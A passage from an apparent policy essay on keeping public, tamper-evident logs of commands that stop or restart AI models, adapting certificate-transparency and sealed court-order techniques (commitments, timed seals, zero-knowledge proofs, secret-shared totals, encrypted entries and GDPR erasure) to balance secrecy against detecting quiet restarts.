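Messeri notes that the requirements were vague from the start and that neither certificate authorities nor browser makers were happy with the results. One version would have required browsers to rebuild the redacted certificate from the full one, which would have taken a fair amount of work. In May 2016, Sleevi announced in *Name Redaction* that Chrome would not recognise redacted certificates as meeting its logging policy. Stradling and Messeri (2017) still hoped to hide private names while keeping most of the security benefits, but their draft, *Domain Label Redaction*, expired that July. Demand for redaction continued, and Ito and Ramirez (2018) warned in *Name Redaction for Mass Devices* that logs could help attackers hijack huge numbers of connected devices.

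Other organisations kept their certificates out of the logs. DigiCert's *Announcements 01-25-2018* (2018) offered customers this choice, although it would cause browser warnings. Some customers opted out to keep names hidden for branding, privacy or network security, according to a later DigiCert notice (2026). DigiCert's *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs* confirms that the choice ended on 1 June 2026, two weeks before Chrome's deadline for authorities to log every publicly trusted certificate. Customers who need secrecy must now use private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default.

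The web therefore settled on full public logging for any certificate meant to be publicly trusted. A similar rule for AI might require public logging for models with outside customers and allow private logs for the rest. But this would exempt models that only a company's own researchers use from public logging, and quiet restarts of those models are among the hardest to detect.

### Why a hash alone hides little

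The simplest way to hide an entry is to publish only its hash, but short entries are easy to guess. Take an entry that contains only a command, a model, a key and a time. Suppose an outsider knows that the company has ten models and five keys, that there are three kinds of command, and that the entry arrived within a particular five-minute period. If the entry gives the time to the second, there are

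10 × 5 × 3 × 300 = 45,000

possible entries. A laptop can hash them all in less than a second and see which one matches. Eskandarian and colleagues rejected hashed domain names for the same reason.

Adding a long random number prevents this, as it does for the committed reason. The result is called a commitment. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) uses a 256-bit random number, so an outsider would have up to 2²⁵⁶ numbers to try for each guess at the text.

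Commitments make monitoring harder because a key's owner can no longer search the log for commands signed by someone who stole the key. Eskandarian and colleagues suggest that owners count entries instead. If the owner of example.com has ordered twelve hidden certificates and the logs contain thirteen, one may be fraudulent. If the logs contain eleven, a log operator may have withheld one. A regulator could check hidden stop commands the same way if the company told it how many to expect, but a journalist without that number could not tell whether any entry was false.

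### A stop sealed for 30 days

A seal hides the text for a limited time. Frankle and colleagues designed their system for US court orders that let investigators obtain people's data from technology companies. Courts seal these orders so suspects do not find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposals inspired the system, complained that courts then forget many sealed orders, so temporary seals become permanent. In the system, judges publish a commitment to each order and the date its seal expires, so the public knows when to ask for the text.

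Suppose the company stops model A on Monday at 10:00 because of a flaw it wants to hide from attackers, and the rules allow a 30-day seal.

1. The head of safety signs the stop command, and the servers obey it at once.
2. The company hashes the command and its reason together with a random number.
3. It submits the hash to the log with the expiry date and a signature.
4. On day 31, a Wednesday, it publishes the command, the reason and the random number.

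Because key K1 controls only model A, an ordinary signature from K1 on the public entry would reveal which model the company had stopped. A group signature avoids this by proving only that one of the company's approved keys signed the entry. Frankle and colleagues suggest the same technique for hiding which judge approved an order.

| Question for a monitor | Day 1 | Day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the entry in the log, under a witnessed tree head? | Yes | Yes |
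| Did an approved key sign it? | Yes, but the monitor cannot tell which | Yes, key K1 |
| Is the seal within the 30-day limit? | Yes | Yes, and the company opened it on time |
| Is it a stop, and of which model? | Unknown | A stop of model A |
| Did K1 have authority over that model? | Unknown | Yes |
| Are any of K1's sequence numbers missing? | Unknown | The monitor can check, once all K1's entries are open |
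| Has the company changed its reason since Monday? | Unknown | No, the text matches the hash |
| Is the reason true? | Unknown | Still unknown |

The restart command also needs a seal, because it identifies the stop it lifts. The servers can still require a logged restart command. The company gives them the command's text and the random number, and they check that the hash of the two matches the one in the log.

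Sealing an entry lets the company hide a restart temporarily. If it restarts model A on Tuesday at 22:00, the public sees only another sealed entry and doesn't learn that it was a restart until 28 and a half days later. The company should have to send the text and random number to the regulator as soon as it submits a sealed entry, and the servers could refuse a sealed restart until the regulator had signed a receipt. This protects against a dishonest company, but if the regulator abuses the power to stop models, somebody else, such as a court, needs to receive the text.

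The company might also refuse to open the seal, or lose the random number. To guard against both, it could split the text and random number among five trustees so that any three can reconstruct them on day 31. Three dishonest trustees could open the seal early, and the loss of any three shares would keep it closed permanently. Extensions also need a limit and a public log entry, because an official could otherwise keep renewing a seal, as Indian officials can with their 15-day shutdown orders.

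Sealing a log entry cannot hide an outage that customers notice. If model A goes offline at 10:00 and a sealed entry from the same company appears at 10:03, most readers will guess that it records the shutdown. Sealing is better at hiding the reason for a stop, or a restriction that affects only a few users.

### Proofs about sealed entries

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Frankle and colleagues built three kinds. The first shows that whoever published a commitment knows its contents and could open it. The second shows that two commitments contain the same text, such as an e-mail address that appears in both a judge's order and the police request to a company. The third shows that a commitment matches one of a large group, without revealing which one.

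On Thursday, the company could use the last kind of proof to show that its sealed restart concerns the same model as one of the latest 100 sealed stops. Monitors would then know that there was a stop for the restart to lift, but not which one. The proofs need little enough storage and computing time for this. Each takes up 287 bytes, not counting the commitments it refers to. In tests with groups of up to 1,000 commitments, creating a proof took up to a couple of minutes and checking one took at most 338 milliseconds.

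These proofs require a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues therefore want several institutions to perform the setup together, which is safe if at least one of them is honest and destroys its part.

*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) goes further and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that an agency has followed secret rules. This is relevant because the US government has not published its framework for reviewing AI models. But a proof needs a rule that a computer can evaluate, so it could show that a seal lasted at most 30 days but not that a model poses a catastrophic risk.

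### Looking up one name at a time

A verifiable random function lets people look up a name without letting them list all the names. Some directories of encryption keys for messaging work this way. Eskandarian and colleagues cite one called CONIKS, which hides both users' names and their keys. A directory of stopped customer accounts could work like this:

1. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key.
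2. For each account name, it uses the secret key to compute a position that looks random, and files the account's status there.
3. A customer asks about their own account. The operator returns the position, a proof that this is the only valid position for that name, and the status stored there.
4. The customer checks the proof with the public key, and uses an inclusion proof to check that the status is in the directory.

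Testing a guess here requires the operator's secret key, so an outsider has to ask the operator, who can limit requests. With ordinary hashes, anyone who copied the directory could test millions of guesses on their own computer.

This would suit a command that halts one customer's account, because the customer could check it and a rival who did not know the account name could not. It would not hide the status of model A, since everyone knows that name and can ask. The public also could no longer read through all the entries, and the operator would learn who is asking about what.

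### Public totals without individual cases

Sometimes the public only needs to know how often officials use a power. Several authorities can compute a total without revealing their own counts to anyone. Suppose three authorities issued 4, 0 and 3 stops last year. Each splits its count into three random-looking shares that add up to it, keeping only the last three digits of the sum, and sends one share to each of three trustees.

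| | Trustee 1 | Trustee 2 | Trustee 3 | Sum, ignoring thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First authority | 212 | 517 | 275 | 4 |
| Second authority | 640 | 81 | 279 | 0 |
| Third authority | 905 | 333 | 765 | 3 |
| Trustee's total, ignoring thousands | 757 | 931 | 319 | 7 |

The trustees publish only their own totals, 757, 931 and 319, which add up to 2,007. Dropping the thousands leaves 7, the number of stops. As long as one trustee keeps its shares private, the other two cannot work out any authority's number from the shares they hold.

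Frankle and colleagues planned to use the twelve US regional appeals courts as trustees for about 900 federal judges. In their simulation, the trustees' part of the calculation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. The system can also count how many judges exceeded a limit, such as ten orders for data from Google, but this is much slower. The tests ran on a single computer with invented numbers. In 2018 the team was exploring a prototype with real judges, according to MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

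The method guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that the numbers going into it are true. Frankle and colleagues assume that judges report truthfully. They rely on trials to expose an agency and a company that collude to log nothing, since a judge can ask whether the evidence has a matching log entry. Secretly restarting an AI model would usually not lead to a trial, so no judge would check for the missing entry.

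Totals also hide little when there are few cases. If the total for May is one and a single large model went offline that month, anyone can infer which model was stopped. Publishing totals less frequently would hide more, but the figures would then reveal less about any particular abuse. Only a handful of companies run the largest AI models, so totals would probably be more useful for stops of individual accounts or agents, of which there may be thousands.

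### Logs that only regulators can read

A simpler arrangement is to encrypt every entry so that only regulators can read it. The public receives the tree heads and the encrypted entries, and can check that nobody has changed or removed any. Frankle and colleagues mention an earlier proposal of this kind for wiretaps, in which only courts and other auditors can open the records.

This protects the bank with the disabled fraud model and still lets a regulator catch a company that logs a restart without telling anyone. But the public has to trust the regulator to read the log and act on it, and outsiders like those who exposed the Fina and eMudhra problems could not check the entries. The arrangement also doesn't protect against a regulator that abuses its power to stop models, unless a second body can read the entries.

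### Erasing personal data from a permanent record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data in some circumstances, for example when it no longer needs the data. Exceptions include records that the law requires, so a stop log that a company keeps voluntarily would probably face more erasure requests than one that a statute requires.

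A stop log could contain personal data in two places. The reason given for a stop might include the name of an employee or a user, and anyone with a list of the key holders can match a key identifier to a particular official.

The operator can delete an entry's text without breaking the log. In the seven-entry tree, if the operator discarded the text of entry 3 but kept its hash, H3, every root would stay the same. But monitors around the world may already have copies of the text, and nothing technical requires them to delete those copies.

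Encryption can make the copies unreadable. Sparysh and Verteletskyi describe how this works in PALA-1:

1. The device encrypts a record's contents with a key that it stores outside the log.
2. It puts a hash of the encrypted contents in the record's header, and the chain links only the headers.
3. To erase the contents, the operator destroys the key and adds a record saying so.

Destroying the key to an encrypted record makes its contents unreadable, but an auditor can still verify the whole chain and see that the record exists. If several records share a key, destroying it erases them all, so a log that has to support individual erasure requests needs a separate key for each person or entry.

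It is less clear whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure, because the encrypted text still exists and anyone who kept a copy of the key could read it. Sparysh and Verteletskyi do not claim that their format satisfies any law. A commitment is safer because the text never enters the log. Once everyone who holds the text and the random number has deleted them, only a hash remains, and nobody can test guesses against it.

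Both methods would also let a company destroy evidence. If it stopped a rival's product on a pretext, it could delete the reason a week later and call this a privacy measure. The regulator should therefore keep a copy for a fixed period, perhaps as long as the company can still face a penalty, and every deletion should require its own log entry. At the end of that period, the regulator could delete an official's name from the list of who holds each key. The log would still show that the stop was signed with K1, but it would be much harder to connect K1 with a person.

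### How much to publish

The best argument for full publicity is that nobody knows in advance whether a customer, a former employee or a stranger will be the one to recognise a false entry. Secrecy also helps abusers to continue. Frankle and colleagues cite the 2016 arrest of a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Companies that receive a secret order often prefer to cooperate because it costs less than going to court.

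The main argument for restricting access to the log is that the harm from publishing an entry can't be undone. Programs read a new entry in a certificate log within seconds, and no one can recall it afterwards. Publicity may also make officials slower to order a justified stop. And a company that fears exposure may keep a command out of the log altogether, as some of DigiCert's customers did with their certificates, so a log that allows some secrecy might be more complete.

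These arguments mostly concern different parts of an entry. For a model with public customers, the command, the model's name, the time and the key could be published immediately, because customers notice most stops and monitors need all four to detect a quiet restart. The reason and the list of machines can stay hidden behind a commitment for a few weeks. Sealing a whole entry seems justified only when the stop leaves other people exposed, as with the bank's fraud model, and even then the seal could end when the model is running again.
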